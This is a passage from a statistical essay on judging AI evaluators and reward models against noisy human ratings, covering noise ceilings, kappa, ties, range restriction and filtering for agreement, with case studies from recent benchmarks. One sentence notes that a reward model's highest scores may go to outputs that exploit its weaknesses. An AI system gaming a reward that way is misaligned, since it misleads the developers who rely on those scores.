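In the right-hand column, the judge gets 25 points from the coin flips whatever it does. The remaining 45 points come from the clear half, so the judge is right on 45 of every 50 clear pairs. The formula would give 78% for this judge and 85% for a perfect judge.

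In general, the real ceiling lies between the human agreement rate and the value from the formula. Define a pair's lean as the share of people who prefer the more popular answer minus the share who prefer the other. It is 1 for a unanimous pair and 0 for a coin flip. Then

human agreement = (1 + average of lean²) / 2

ceiling = (1 + average lean) / 2

The formula estimates the average lean by taking the square root of the average squared lean. This estimate is correct if every pair has the same lean and too high otherwise. At the other extreme, where every lean is 0 or 1, squaring changes nothing, so the true ceiling equals human agreement.

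For InstructGPT, the ceiling could therefore be anywhere from 73% to 84%. If raters disagreed only on pairs where they chose at random, only about 45% of the pairs would have a right choice, and the reward models would have chosen correctly on nearly all of those. The two published percentages are as consistent with this explanation as with a corrected accuracy of 83%.

### Why a graded score keeps the square-root ceiling

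Spearman's formula still gives the right correlation in the extreme case. The mistake comes from turning that correlation back into an accuracy.

With choices coded as +1 and −1, a pair's true score is the average code over the pool, which is +1 or −1 for a clear pair and 0 for a coin flip. A judge that has to choose gives +1 or −1 to the coin flips too, so even if it gets every clear pair right, its choices correlate with the true scores at only 0.71. The correction recovers this value, since 75% agreement is a correlation of 0.50, and 0.50 / √0.50 = 0.71. But a correlation of 0.71 means an accuracy of 85% only when all the true scores are equally far from zero.

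A judge that gives graded scores doesn't have to pick one answer in each pair. If it scores each pair by the share of people who prefer the first answer minus the share who prefer the second, its score equals the true score, and its correlation with one person's labels reaches the usual noise ceiling of √0.50 = 0.71. This ceiling holds even if some pairs are noisier than others, because it requires only that labels average out to the true score on each pair.

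Many reward models already produce what such a test needs. Ouyang and colleagues trained theirs so that the difference between two answers' scores represents the log odds that a labeler prefers one to the other. A developer can convert this difference into a probability p and correlate 2p − 1 with the labels. This is better than correlating the raw difference, which can keep growing after nearly everyone already agrees. With human agreement of 72.6%, the ceiling for the correlation between 2p − 1 and the labels is √0.452 = 0.67, regardless of how the difficulty varies.

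### Five designers per pair

More labels per pair can show how difficulty varies from pair to pair, but such data are rare. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that the PRISM dataset has only one participant per conversation and that HelpSteer2 provides combined scores without individual ratings. One of the four datasets in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) has a single labeler for most comparisons.

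In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had professional designers compare images, such as posters and logos, from four image generators on nine criteria including typography and colour harmony. Five designers judged each of the 4,320 pairs. They split 5–0 on 17.3% of pairs, 4–1 on 36.1% and 3–2 on 46.6%. Two designers chosen at random agree on every 5–0 pair, on 60% of the 4–1 pairs and on 40% of the 3–2 pairs, so human agreement was 57.6%. That makes the reliability of one designer's choice only 0.15.

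Here are the splits that three accounts of the disagreement would produce, all with human agreement of 57.6%:

| | Observed | Equal noise | Unanimous pairs and coin flips | 54% coin flips, 79% agreement with the favourite on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 16.5% | 20.5% | 17.3% |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 38.6% | 26.5% | 36.1% |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 44.9% | 53.0% | 46.6% |
| Ceiling with one designer's labels | | 69% | 58% | 63% |

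The splits rule out the mixture of unanimous pairs and coin flips. Equal noise nearly fits them, but the mixture in the last column fits exactly, and its ceiling is six points lower. Other mixtures would fit too, so the ceiling remains somewhat uncertain even with five votes per pair.

The comparison between the judges and a designer depends less on this choice. Zhu and colleagues scored judges against the majority of the five designers. The best existing model reached 54.3%, and a small model trained on the designers' choices reached 61.1%. With equal noise, the majority is right 83% of the time, and the trained model's corrected accuracy is 67%, compared with 69% for one designer. With the mixture in the last column, the trained model is right on 78% of the pairs that have an answer, and one designer on 79%. Either way, the trained model is about as accurate as one designer, although training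 on these particular designers' choices gave it an advantage.

Zhu and colleagues make the 61.1% look less favourable by comparing it with a "single-rater ceiling" of 74.1%. They describe this ceiling as one designer's accuracy against the other four, but they calculate it as the average share of the five votes that went to the majority, so each designer's own vote counts towards the majority. Designers who voted at random would score 69% on this measure. Comparing each designer with only the other four, and counting a 2–2 split as half an agreement, gives 60%.

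### Speech that is too good to rank

How much people agree can also depend on the quality of the systems being compared. In *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards*, Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues (2026) tested whether automatic predictors of speech quality could pick the clip that listeners preferred. Developers use these predictors to evaluate text-to-speech systems and as rewards in training. The BVCC dataset comes from older systems, and many of its clips have audible defects. For the TTS-HP dataset, fifteen people compared each pair of clips from four commercial systems that sound clean.

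Asonitis and colleagues split the listeners at random into two half-panels and compared which clip the majority of each half preferred. The two majorities agreed on 81% of pairs in BVCC but only 53% in TTS-HP, where 50% would be expected by chance. The best predictor agreed with listeners on 90.9% of pairs in BVCC and 52.8% in TTS-HP.

The predictors were scored against the full panel, so the half-panel reliabilities need adjusting. If a majority vote behaves roughly like an average, the Spearman–Brown formula raises the reliability from 0.06 to 0.11 in TTS-HP and from 0.62 to 0.77 in BVCC. This puts the ceiling on agreement between 56% and 67% in TTS-HP and between 88% and 94% in BVCC. Most of the predictors' fall from 90.9% in BVCC to 52.8% in TTS-HP is therefore due to the listeners in TTS-HP having little shared preference. Since 52.8% is below the TTS-HP range, the predictors probably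 also miss some of the preference those listeners do share.

The predictors still preferred a clean clip to a copy with added broadband noise at least 98% of the time, but this ability is of little use for choosing between two clips without defects.

The paper's main human ceiling is higher, at 88.7% for BVCC and 76.4% for TTS-HP. It is the share of listeners who sided with the majority, but only on pairs with a clear majority, whereas the predictors also had to judge closer pairs. Three predictors exceeded this ceiling in BVCC, so it isn't a limit on what a predictor can do. Asonitis and colleagues call the half-panel figure "a stricter floor", and it is the better starting point for a correction because it comes from two separate groups of listeners.

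### A stable average of unstable choices

A reliability estimate can also be far higher than the actual reliability of the labels a judge has to predict. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied where to put an advertisement in a chatbot's answer. Annotators compared versions of the same answer with the ad at the front, early, late or at the end, and chose the one they preferred or called a tie. They did this with and without a label marking the ad as sponsored.

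To test how stable the results were, Ai and colleagues repeatedly split the 258 conversations into random halves, estimated from each half how much people liked each of the four positions, and correlated the two sets of estimates. For overall preference, the reliability was 0.975 with the sponsorship label and 0.966 without it. They add that these figures "do not define a human performance ceiling".

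They are right not to accept that interpretation, because the 0.975 describes four averages, each based on hundreds of comparisons, whereas the judges had to predict individual choices. The best of eight leading language models predicted 48.1% of those choices with the label and 50.3% without it. Dividing by √0.975 would barely change any figure, which would suggest that almost all the error came from the models.

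The average preferences were stable but not strong. With the label, and leaving ties aside, the estimates imply that people preferred an ad at the end to one late in the answer about 59% of the time. This may be because people were inconsistent, or because the end was better in some conversations and worse in others. A good judge could predict the choices in the second case but not in the first. The dataset can't distinguish these explanations because it has only one judgement for each comparison and question. To estimate the highest agreement a judge could reach, the researchers would need a second person's answers on at least some of the same comparisons.

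Model rankings can be stable for the same reason. In *Whose Gold?*, two groups of annotators disagreed substantially about individual items but ranked six models identically.

### What ties change

Without a tie option, raters who have no preference must still choose, so they pick at random. A tie option replaces some of these random choices with a record that the rater had no preference, which is informative as long as raters use the option in the same way.

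Many tests then discard the ties. *DualEval* (2026) checked its reward models only on pairs with a clear human winner, and *HandWorldBench* left human ties out of its agreement rates. The discarded pairs are probably harder than average. In *HandWorldBench*, people called a tie in 45% of their judgements of temporal coherence (whether a video stays consistent over time), more than on any other dimension. Agreement on the remaining pairs was also lowest for this dimension. A human agreement rate that includes ties isn't comparable to a judge's accuracy on pairs without them.

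Keeping ties as a third answer lowers accuracy even if the judge is no worse. In *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a reward model scored 73.68% without ties and 65.36% with them. Random guessing would score 50% without ties and 33% with them, so the model achieved 47% of the possible improvement over guessing in the first test and 48% in the second. These scores can't be corrected for rater unreliability from the published labels alone, because Jin and colleagues discarded the pairs on which their three annotators gave conflicting answers.

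The formula for corrected accuracy also changes with three possible answers. If a wrong label is equally likely to be either of the two wrong answers, then

human agreement = (1 − e)² + e² / 2

corrected accuracy = (observed agreement − e / 2) / (1 − 3e / 2)

Suppose people agree on 60% of pairs and a judge agrees with them on 50%. The three-answer formula gives an error rate of 0.25 and a corrected accuracy of 60%. The two-answer formula would give 50%, the accuracy of guessing between two answers. With three answers, a judge that guessed would agree with people on only about a third of pairs.

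The two possible errors are probably not equally common. A rater who slightly prefers the first answer is more likely to call a tie by mistake than to choose the second. Coding the choices as +1, 0 and −1 and correlating them handles this better, since a tie then counts as a smaller disagreement than a reversal. Spearman's formula applies directly to these correlations.

A judge's own ties also affect how its agreement rate should be interpreted. Zhu and colleagues showed each pair to their language-model judges in both orders and gave half credit when the verdicts conflicted. One small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, chose the same position both times on 77.5% of pairs, so its verdicts on those pairs conflicted. Its score of 53.0% implies that it was right on about 63% of the remaining pairs. A judge slightly better than chance on every pair could get the same score, but would be less useful to a developer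 who can send the inconsistent cases to a person.

### What kappa changes

When two answers are equally common, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 2 × agreement − 1. Kappa then equals the correlation between two people's answers coded as +1 and −1, so it can serve as the reliability of one label. In *IsoVRBench* (2026), for example, annotators comparing video generators agreed 59.4% of the time, which implies a kappa of 0.19. The paper reports 0.18 for a closely related version of kappa.

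A low kappa can come from systematic disagreement as well as random error. In *IsoVRBench*, each of three annotation rounds ranked the generators consistently, but the rankings differed between rounds. Adding more comparisons to one round would not have removed that difference.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one answer is much more common than the other. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators checked whether 200 pairs of test materials were properly matched. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5%. Chance agreement was also 99.5%, which makes kappa 0. Using this kappa as the reliability in Spearman's formula would require dividing by zero. The annotators may have been excellent, but a single rejection provides no evidence of whether they could agree on which pairs to reject. Randomizing the order of two answers prevents this problem for preferences,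 but not for labels such as "safe" and "unsafe".

Unequal difficulty affects kappa the same way it affects agreement. If half the pairs are clear and people choose at random on the other half, a perfect judge that has to choose gets a kappa of only 0.50, the same as two people get with each other.

Kappa also makes it easy to compare a judge with people on unequal terms. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026) had four people and a language model rate, on a three-point scale, how well images matched a description. They note that the model's weighted kappa with the majority of the four, 0.729, was higher than the kappa between any two of the people. But a majority rating is less noisy than one person's, so this comparison favours the model.

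The model's kappa with each person averaged 0.56, compared with 0.53 between two people. This fairer comparison still suggests the model was at least as good as a typical annotator. If we treat 0.53 as the reliability of one person's ratings, the average of four people's ratings has a reliability of 0.82 and a noise ceiling of 0.91. The model's correlation with that average was 0.70, so a good deal of its disagreement with people remains after the correction.

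## How the spread of quality in the labelled sample changes the result

Rater noise lowers measured agreement more when the items are similar in quality. The marks for the eight essays in the first example had an error variance of 21 and a reliability of 0.5, with true scores from 53 to 67. In a large set of essays like the middle four (C to F), true scores would run only from 57 to 63, with a variance of 5. With errors of the same size, reliability would drop to 5 / (5 + 21) = 0.19, and a perfect judge would correlate with the marks at 0.44 instead of 0.71.

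The rater is as careful as before and the judge is still perfect. Reliability and correlation both depend on the population of items, so a figure for either is hard to interpret without knowing which items it came from.

### Reliability under a different spread

Let ρ be the reliability in the population of interest, and let u be the standard deviation of the ratings in the sample divided by their standard deviation in the population. Errors make up a share 1 − ρ of the population's variance. If errors are equally large in the sample, the error variance stays the same while the total variance is multiplied by u². The share of error becomes (1 − ρ) / u², so

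reliability in the sample = 1 − (1 − ρ) / u²

With a population reliability of 0.80, this gives:

| u | Reliability in the sample | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

A value of u below 1 is called range restriction, and a value above 1 is called range enhancement. Under range restriction, the spread of the true scores shrinks more than the spread of the ratings, because the ratings also include noise, which doesn't shrink. At u = 0.6, the true scores have only 45% of their original spread. In this example u cannot go below 0.45, because at that point all the items have the same true score and the ratings differ only because of noise.

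When quality varies little across a sample, a judge's scores can correlate poorly with human scores even if the judge makes no large mistakes. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), an automated judge and 16 experts scored a model's advice from 1 to 5. Most of the judge's scores were within a point of the experts' average. But both gave nearly all the advice top marks for how actionable it was, and the rank correlation between their scores on that measure was not statistically significant.

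A narrow range of quality can also be blamed for low agreement that it doesn't fully explain. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026) compared the accuracy of several models on open-ended exam questions as graded by people and by GPT-4o. The two sets of accuracies correlated at 0.90 in science but at about zero in Japanese, where the human-graded accuracies were all near 25%. The paper attributes the low correlation to this narrow range, the small number of questions (four) and some models to which the judge gave 0%. Without the open-weight models, the correlation was −0.60. A narrow range alone only pulls a correlation towards zero, so something else must have made it negative.

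### Reliability from one set of items, correlation from another

Suppose a judge correlates with the true scores at 0.80 in a population where one rating has a reliability of 0.80. It then correlates with the ratings at 0.80 × √0.80 = 0.72. Now take a sample of middling items with u = 0.6, in which the variance of the true scores is a fifth of its population value. The true scores contribute 0.64 of the variance in the judge's scores in the population, but only 0.13 on the same scale in the sample. The judge's own deviations still contribute 0.36, so its correlation with the true scores falls to √(0.13 / 0.49) = 0.51. The reliability of one rating falls to 0.44, so the judge's correlation with the ratings is 0.51 × √0.44 = 0.34.

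| Correlation from | Reliability from | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full population (0.72) | Full population (0.80) | 0.80 |
| Middling items (0.34) | Middling items (0.44) | 0.51 |
| Full population (0.72) | Middling items (0.44) | 1.07 |
| Middling items (0.34) | Full population (0.80) | 0.38 |

Each of the top two rows is correct for its own set of items. The 1.07 is obviously wrong, but the 0.38 could be mistaken for an ordinary result from a poor judge.

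The third row is easy to produce by accident, because second ratings cost money and spending it on the hard items seems sensible. Suppose half the items are hard, with a true-score variance of 0.2 and an error variance of 0.3, while the easy half has variances of 1.4 and 0.1. If both halves have the same average quality, the whole set has a true-score variance of 0.8 and an error variance of 0.2, so its reliability is 0.80, as before. Someone who double-labels only the hard half will find a reliability of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.40 and "correct" the judge's 0.72 to 1.13.

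It helps to apply the sample's error variance, rather than its reliability, to the full set. Half the average squared difference between two ratings of an item estimates the error variance. Dividing this by the variance of all the ratings and subtracting the result from one gives a reliability for the full set. This method fully corrects the result in the example of the middling items, where the errors were of normal size. It only partly corrects the result in the example of the hard items, where it gives a reliability of 0.70 and a corrected correlation of 0.86, because errors on hard items are larger. To correct the rest, the researcher must also double-label some easy items and weight the two groups by how common they are in the full set.

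In *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020) estimate the error variance from the double-scored responses and the total variance from all responses. The double-scored responses must still be a random sample, because the method assumes that rater error is unrelated to the item and its true score. They leave open how the method performs when some items are harder to score than others.

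Reliability estimates from disputed items are worse still. Many labelling projects collect two labels per item and pay for a third only when the first two conflict. If there are only two possible answers, the third label must match exactly one of the first two, so it agrees with a randomly chosen earlier label 50% of the time. A reliability calculated from these items is therefore zero, however good the raters are.

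### Outputs that a reward model has picked

A developer might generate ten times as many outputs as she needs, keep the tenth with the highest reward-model scores, and pay people to rate only those. She then uses the ratings to check the reward model. If the model's scores are normally distributed, the spread of scores in the top tenth is about 0.4 times the original spread.

What this does to the correlation follows from fitting a straight line that predicts the ratings from the reward model's scores. Selecting on those scores keeps one end of the line, but it changes neither the slope nor the scatter of the ratings around the line. Let R be the correlation among all outputs, and let u now be the ratio of the standard deviations of the reward model's scores. In the full set, the line explains a share R² of the variance in the ratings and leaves 1 − R². After selection it explains only u²R²,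 while the scatter is still 1 − R². The correlation among the selected outputs is therefore

r = uR / √(1 − R² + u²R²)

With R = 0.80 and u = 0.4, this gives 0.32 / 0.68 = 0.47. Solving for R gives the correction:

R = r / √[r² + u²(1 − r²)]

Karl Pearson worked out corrections of this kind in 1903, but this one is usually named after Robert Thorndike, who popularized it in a 1949 textbook on personnel selection.

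The correction is appropriate if the developer wants to know how well the reward model separates good outputs from bad ones straight from the generator, in which case the answer is 0.80. If she plans to use the model's scores to rank outputs that have already passed the filter, the relevant figure is 0.47, and correcting it would mislead her.

Thorndike's simple formula also assumes that the judge under test selected the outputs. Often a reward model filters the outputs and a different model judges those that remain. For example, the ratings might correlate, across all outputs, at 0.60 with the judge and at 0.70 with the reward model, while the judge and the reward model correlate at 0.50. Keeping the top 30% by reward score leaves the judge's scores with 90% of their spread, but their correlation with the ratings falls to 0.47, because the filter has removed much of the variation in quality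 that both sets of scores reflect. Putting u = 0.90 into the simple formula raises the 0.47 only to 0.51. Thorndike's longer formula for this case recovers the 0.60, but it also needs the reward model's scores for the rejected outputs, so those scores are worth saving.

The range of quality can be narrow even if nobody has filtered the sample. A judge that picks the best of several answers to one prompt must tell apart answers that may be much alike, whereas validation usually pools answers to thousands of prompts. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. GPT-5's scores correlated with reference scores at 0.47 across all the answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference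 scores. By these figures, agreement about which prompts get better answers contributes 0.41 of the 0.47, and agreement about which answer to a prompt is better contributes 0.06.

Choosing the answer the judge scored highest gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given. This was partly because the judge used only about 20 different scores, and about two-thirds of the comparisons were ties. On a set of matched pairs, asking the judge directly which of two answers was better raised the figure from 21% to 61%, although some pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, which made the test easier. The judge could evidently detect differences that its scores did not record, and correcting for range or rater noise would not have revealed this.

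### Correcting for noise does not undo selection

Suppose a single human rating has a reliability of 0.80 across all outputs. The reward model's correlation with the ratings is 0.80, so its correlation with the true scores is 0.80 / √0.80 = 0.89. Selecting the top outputs reduces the variance of the ratings to 0.46 of its original value, while the noise variance stays at 0.20 of that value, so the reliability falls to 1 − 0.20 / 0.46 = 0.57. The measured correlation among the selected outputs is 0.47, and correcting it for noise gives 0.47 / √0.57 = 0.62.

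The 0.62 is accurate, but it describes the selected outputs. Spearman's formula does nothing about the missing low-scoring outputs. To get back to 0.89, the developer needs both corrections, and she can make them in either order as long as each reliability matches the stage at which she uses it:

| Order | After the first correction | After the second correction |
|---|---|---|
| Noise first, with the reliability among selected outputs (0.57) | 0.62 | 0.89 |
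| Range first, then noise with the reliability among all outputs (0.80) | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Noise first, with the reliability among all outputs (0.80) | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Range first, then noise with the reliability among selected outputs (0.57) | 0.80 | 1.06 |

The mistakes in the bottom two rows are easy to make because selecting on one variable also narrows the spread of the other. The psychologists Oswald and Converse make this point about hiring tests, and warn that applying the corrections one after another is less simple than it looks.

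For noise in the reward model's own scores, the order of the two corrections does matter. An output gets into the top tenth partly because it is good and partly because the model happened to score it high on that run, so the errors among the selected outputs are no longer random. If the scores have a reliability of 0.90 among all outputs, the formula from the start of this section gives 1 − 0.10 / 0.16 = 0.38 at u = 0.4, whereas running the model again on the selected outputs would give a correlation of about 0.64 with the first run. The formula fails because selecting on the scores has also narrowed the spread of the errors. The correct order is therefore to undo the selection first and then correct for noise using the reliability among all outputs.

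Each correction for range adds assumptions to those of Spearman's formula. The relation between scores and ratings has to be linear across the whole range of quality, including the part where nobody has collected ratings. This is doubtful for a reward model that developers have optimized against, since its highest scores may go to outputs that exploit its weaknesses. If the line flattens at the top, extrapolating from the top tenth will underestimate how well the reward model works on ordinary outputs, and a correlation from ordinary outputs will overestimate how well it works at the top.

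The correction also requires the ratings to scatter equally around the regression line along its whole length. On a five-point scale they probably don't, because ratings of excellent outputs cluster at 5. The correction also requires knowing what determined which outputs the raters saw. If someone deletes embarrassing outputs beforehand and leaves no record of how she chose them, no formula can correct for the selection.

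### A speech predictor on easy and hard subsets

Dividing by the noise ceiling can make range restriction look like a weakness in the judge. In *Rho-Perfect*, Cumlin (2026) tested DNSMOS Pro, which predicts how people will rate the quality of a speech clip, on 2,500 clips with five ratings each. Cumlin used the variation among each clip's ratings to estimate a ceiling for the whole set and for three subsets: clips with a bandpass filter (which removes high and low frequencies), clean clips, and clips with distortion in bursts.

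| Clips | Correlation | Ceiling | Correlation / ceiling | Ratio expected from spread alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.873 | 0.954 | 0.92 | |
| Bandpass filtered | 0.934 | 0.969 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Clean | 0.621 | 0.816 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Bursty distortions | 0.392 | 0.701 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

Cumlin takes the low ceilings for clean and bursty clips as a sign of less reliable ratings, and the remaining gaps as room to improve the model. The gaps look large, since even after the correction for noise, the predictor's agreement with raters falls from 0.92 on all clips to 0.56 on the bursty ones.

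The last column of the table comes from a calculation that Cumlin does not make. If raters' errors were equally large in every subset, the ceilings would imply that ratings of the clean clips had about 0.52 times the spread of the full set, the bursty clips 0.42 times and the filtered clips 1.21 times. If the predictor's errors were also equally large in every subset, its ratio to the ceiling would have been 0.71 on clean clips, 0.57 on bursty ones and 0.94 on filtered ones, close to what Cumlin found in all three cases. The predictor may therefore be no worse at judging bursty distortion than anything else, and its ratio may be low on the bursty clips because they were similar in quality.

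This explanation assumes the errors are equally large, which is unlikely to be exactly true. Cumlin's estimator was designed for ratings whose noise differs between items. The standard deviation of the ratings in each subset would show whether the spreads differ this much, and the predictor's average error in rating points would show whether it does worse on some kinds of clip. Researchers who compare a judge across subsets should report both figures alongside the correlations.

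### Samples with too much variety

Range enhancement, where the labelled sample varies more in quality than the full set of outputs, makes a judge look better than it is. Suppose a judge's scores correlate with human ratings at 0.50 among all outputs, and a researcher who wants a good mix of quality has people rate only the outputs in the judge's top and bottom tenths. The judge's scores in this sample have 1.8 times the spread they have among all outputs, and the correlation rises to 0.72. A test set that pairs the answers of a strong model with those of a very weak one has the same effect.

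Researchers sometimes widen the range for good reasons. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, collected 2,500 answers from 25 models and had three language models judge traits such as guardedness (how cautious an answer is). He could get human ratings for only 300 of the answers, so he picked these partly by the judges' scores to cover the whole range. When he averaged the scores for each model, people and judges correlated at 0.78 on guardedness in those 300 answers, but at 0.63 when the judges' averages included all 2,500. Contreras warns that the widened range favours the agreement figures from the smaller set.

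However, the range is probably not the main reason for the difference. By Thorndike's formula, the spread would have to be about 1.5 times larger to turn 0.63 into 0.78. Drawing equally from the bottom, middle and top thirds of the scores, as Contreras roughly did, doesn't by itself widen the range, because a random sample also contains about a third from each. People and judges were also now rating the same answers. If a model gave unusually cautious answers among its share of the 300, this would have affected both sets of ratings.

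Contreras estimates the reliability of the human averages for guardedness at 0.62. Dividing by its square root raises an agreement of 0.63 to 0.80, but it raises 0.78 to 0.99, which would make the judges nearly perfect. The reliability estimate comes from comparing random halves of each model's ratings. These halves often cover different answers, so the estimate counts some of the chance variation in a model's answers as error. When the judges have scored the same answers as the human raters, that variation affects both sets of scores in the same way, so 0.62 is too low a reliability to use with the 0.78.

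### Overcorrection in personnel selection

Psychologists who study hiring have a lot of experience with these corrections and still disagree about them. An employer has performance ratings only for the people it hired but wants to know how well a test would predict performance among all applicants. The correction requires the spread of test scores among applicants, which most studies don't report. Meta-analyses therefore took the ratio between the spread among hires and the spread among applicants from the few studies that had it and applied it to all the others.

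Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argue that those few studies were unrepresentative. Only a study that tests applicants can report the applicants' spread, and in such studies the employer has often used the test to decide whom to hire. Most studies test current employees who were hired some other way. A European meta-analysis of cognitive tests included 120 studies, 78% of which had tested current employees. It took its ratio from 20 studies, in which applicants' scores were on average 1.61 times as spread out as those of the people hired. Correcting for this and for noise in the performance ratings raised the average correlation from 0.29 to 0.62. In a similar British analysis, the correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.48.

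In the European analysis, 53% of the studies behind the ratio inferred it from the employer's hiring rate rather than measuring it. This inference assumes that the employer looked only at the test. Sackett and colleagues use college admissions data to show how far off it can be. The 174 colleges made offers to 62% of applicants on average, which would imply a ratio of 1.54 for scores on the SAT admissions test, but the actual ratio was 1.2.

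"Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection" recommends making no correction for a narrowed range of scores in studies of current employees, unless there is a credible ratio of the spread of scores among employees to the spread among applicants. This is because selecting people by some other method barely narrows their test scores. If an employer hires the top 30% on an interview that correlates with the test at 0.5, the test scores keep 90% of their spread. Without these corrections, the average correlations with job performance drop by 0.10 to 0.20 for many hiring methods.

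In *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023) reply that a lack of information about restriction does not mean there was none, and that even a ratio of 0.90 can call for a substantial correction. They are right about the size of the correction. Suppose that the test and the interview each correlate with performance at 0.30 among applicants. Hiring the top 30% on the interview lowers the test's correlation with performance to 0.22, although the test scores lose only a tenth of their spread. As with the filtered outputs, the change in the test's own spread understates the fall in correlation. But this doesn't justify using a ratio from studies where people were selected on the test itself, and Sackett and colleagues have the better argument on that point.

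In *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”* (2023), Sackett and his co-authors say that researchers should correct the figure when they know the ratio and otherwise leave it uncorrected. An influential 1983 estimate put employees' spread on a government aptitude test at 0.67 times that of applicants. Using a later reanalysis of the underlying reports, Sackett and his co-authors get 0.86. With the simple formula, an observed correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.42 with the old ratio and 0.34 with the new one.

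The dispute continues. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* maintains that the vast majority of studies of current employees need the correction and that many contain the information needed to make it. *The need for considered estimation versus conservative estimation* (2025) recommends thoughtfully correcting the estimates for all hiring methods and testing how much the results depend on the assumptions.

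An employer cannot go back and test the applicants it turned away years ago, but a developer checking an automated judge can usually run it cheaply on every output, including the rejected ones. She can therefore measure the ratio and does not need to borrow one from another dataset. She can also have people rate a few hundred outputs sampled at random before filtering, which gives her the correlation among all outputs without any correction for range.

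## Samples that keep only clear or agreed examples

Even developers who have people rate a random sample may not use all of it. Test sets often leave out items on which raters disagreed, felt unsure or gave nearly equal scores, because a label that the next rater might reverse seems a poor standard for evaluating a judge. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, for example, kept only strong preferences because people repeated those more often than slight ones.

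Filtering for agreement removes hard items, as intended. It also keeps items on which the raters happened to make the same mistake, and discards easy items on which a rater made a mistake.

### What two matching labels are worth

Suppose two people each choose between the answers in a pair, and a developer keeps only the 75% of pairs on which they agree. Their agreement on the remaining pairs is 100%, but it would be 100% even if both had chosen by tossing coins. A more useful figure is how often a third person, whose ratings were not used in the filtering, would choose the same answer.

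With two options and interchangeable raters, one can calculate this exactly. Three votes on a pair either all match or split two to one, and in a split, one of the three possible pairings of voters agrees. If two people agree on a share A of all pairs and three people agree on a share t, then A = t + (1 − t) / 3, so t = (3A − 1) / 2. The developer keeps a share A of the pairs, so

new rater's agreement with the kept labels = (3A − 1) / (2A)

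When A is 75%, this is 83%. The same counting works for a judge that agrees with one person on a share B of all pairs:

judge's agreement with the kept labels = (A + 2B − 1) / (2A)

A judge that agreed with single labels on 70% of pairs will agree with the kept labels on 77%, even though the judge has not changed. The developer learns nothing new from the filtered test, since she could have calculated the 77% from the 75% and the 70%.

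These figures don't depend on why people disagree. If every label is equally likely to be wrong, the remaining pairs are as hard as before, but 97% of their labels are right instead of 85% because two people agreed on each one. If instead half the original pairs were clear and people chose at random on the other half, a third of the remaining pairs are ones on which two people agreed by chance. A perfect judge would agree with 97% of the kept labels in the first case and 83% in the second.

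Selecting pairs by score gap has a similar weakness. Suppose a single rating has a reliability of 0.5, scores have a standard deviation of one point, and the developer keeps pairs that one rater scored two points apart. On average, half of that gap is error, so a new rater's scores will differ by about one point. If scores are normally distributed, the new rater will put the two items in the same order 79% of the time, compared with 67% for pairs chosen at random. In about 8% of the kept pairs, the true scores are in the opposite order.

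Selecting examples by rater confidence is less direct than selecting them by agreement. A rater can be confident and wrong, so one has to check whether other raters agree more often with confident judgements than with less confident ones.

### A benchmark of research taste

In *TASTE: Can AI Models Judge AI Safety Research Proposals?*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) made that check at each stage of building a test set. Their benchmark, The AI Safety Taste Evaluation, is unrelated to Zhu and colleagues' designers' comparisons, which have the same acronym. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write three proposals for each of 45 research questions. Most of the questions came from working backwards from 93 proposals that people had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship.

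Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. Each gave every proposal an overall score from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (the level of a full-time safety researcher), and rated their confidence on that question as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, whose members discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The pairs did not discuss the question with each other, so each pair's ratings could be used as an independent check on the other's.

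Before the discussions, researchers from different pairs preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. Here is their agreement by the confidence of the researcher whose preference was under test:

| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not bring the two pairs closer overall. Only the strong-confidence judgements improved, and they made up about a fifth of the comparisons. Perhaps discussion mainly helped the researchers learn which of their judgements to trust. In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal and 9% because one didn't know about earlier work, and a colleague can correct both. Another 23% came from different expectations about what would work, and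 21% from different ways of weighing importance, tractability and novelty. The 68% is the highest figure in the table and rests on only 65 comparisons, so it probably overstates the filter's benefit a little.

For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart after discussion, with strong confidence in both scores. Most of these pairs combine proposals written for different questions. One proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs that met these criteria, so they also limited each proposal to ten appearances. That left 92 pairs built from 50 proposals.

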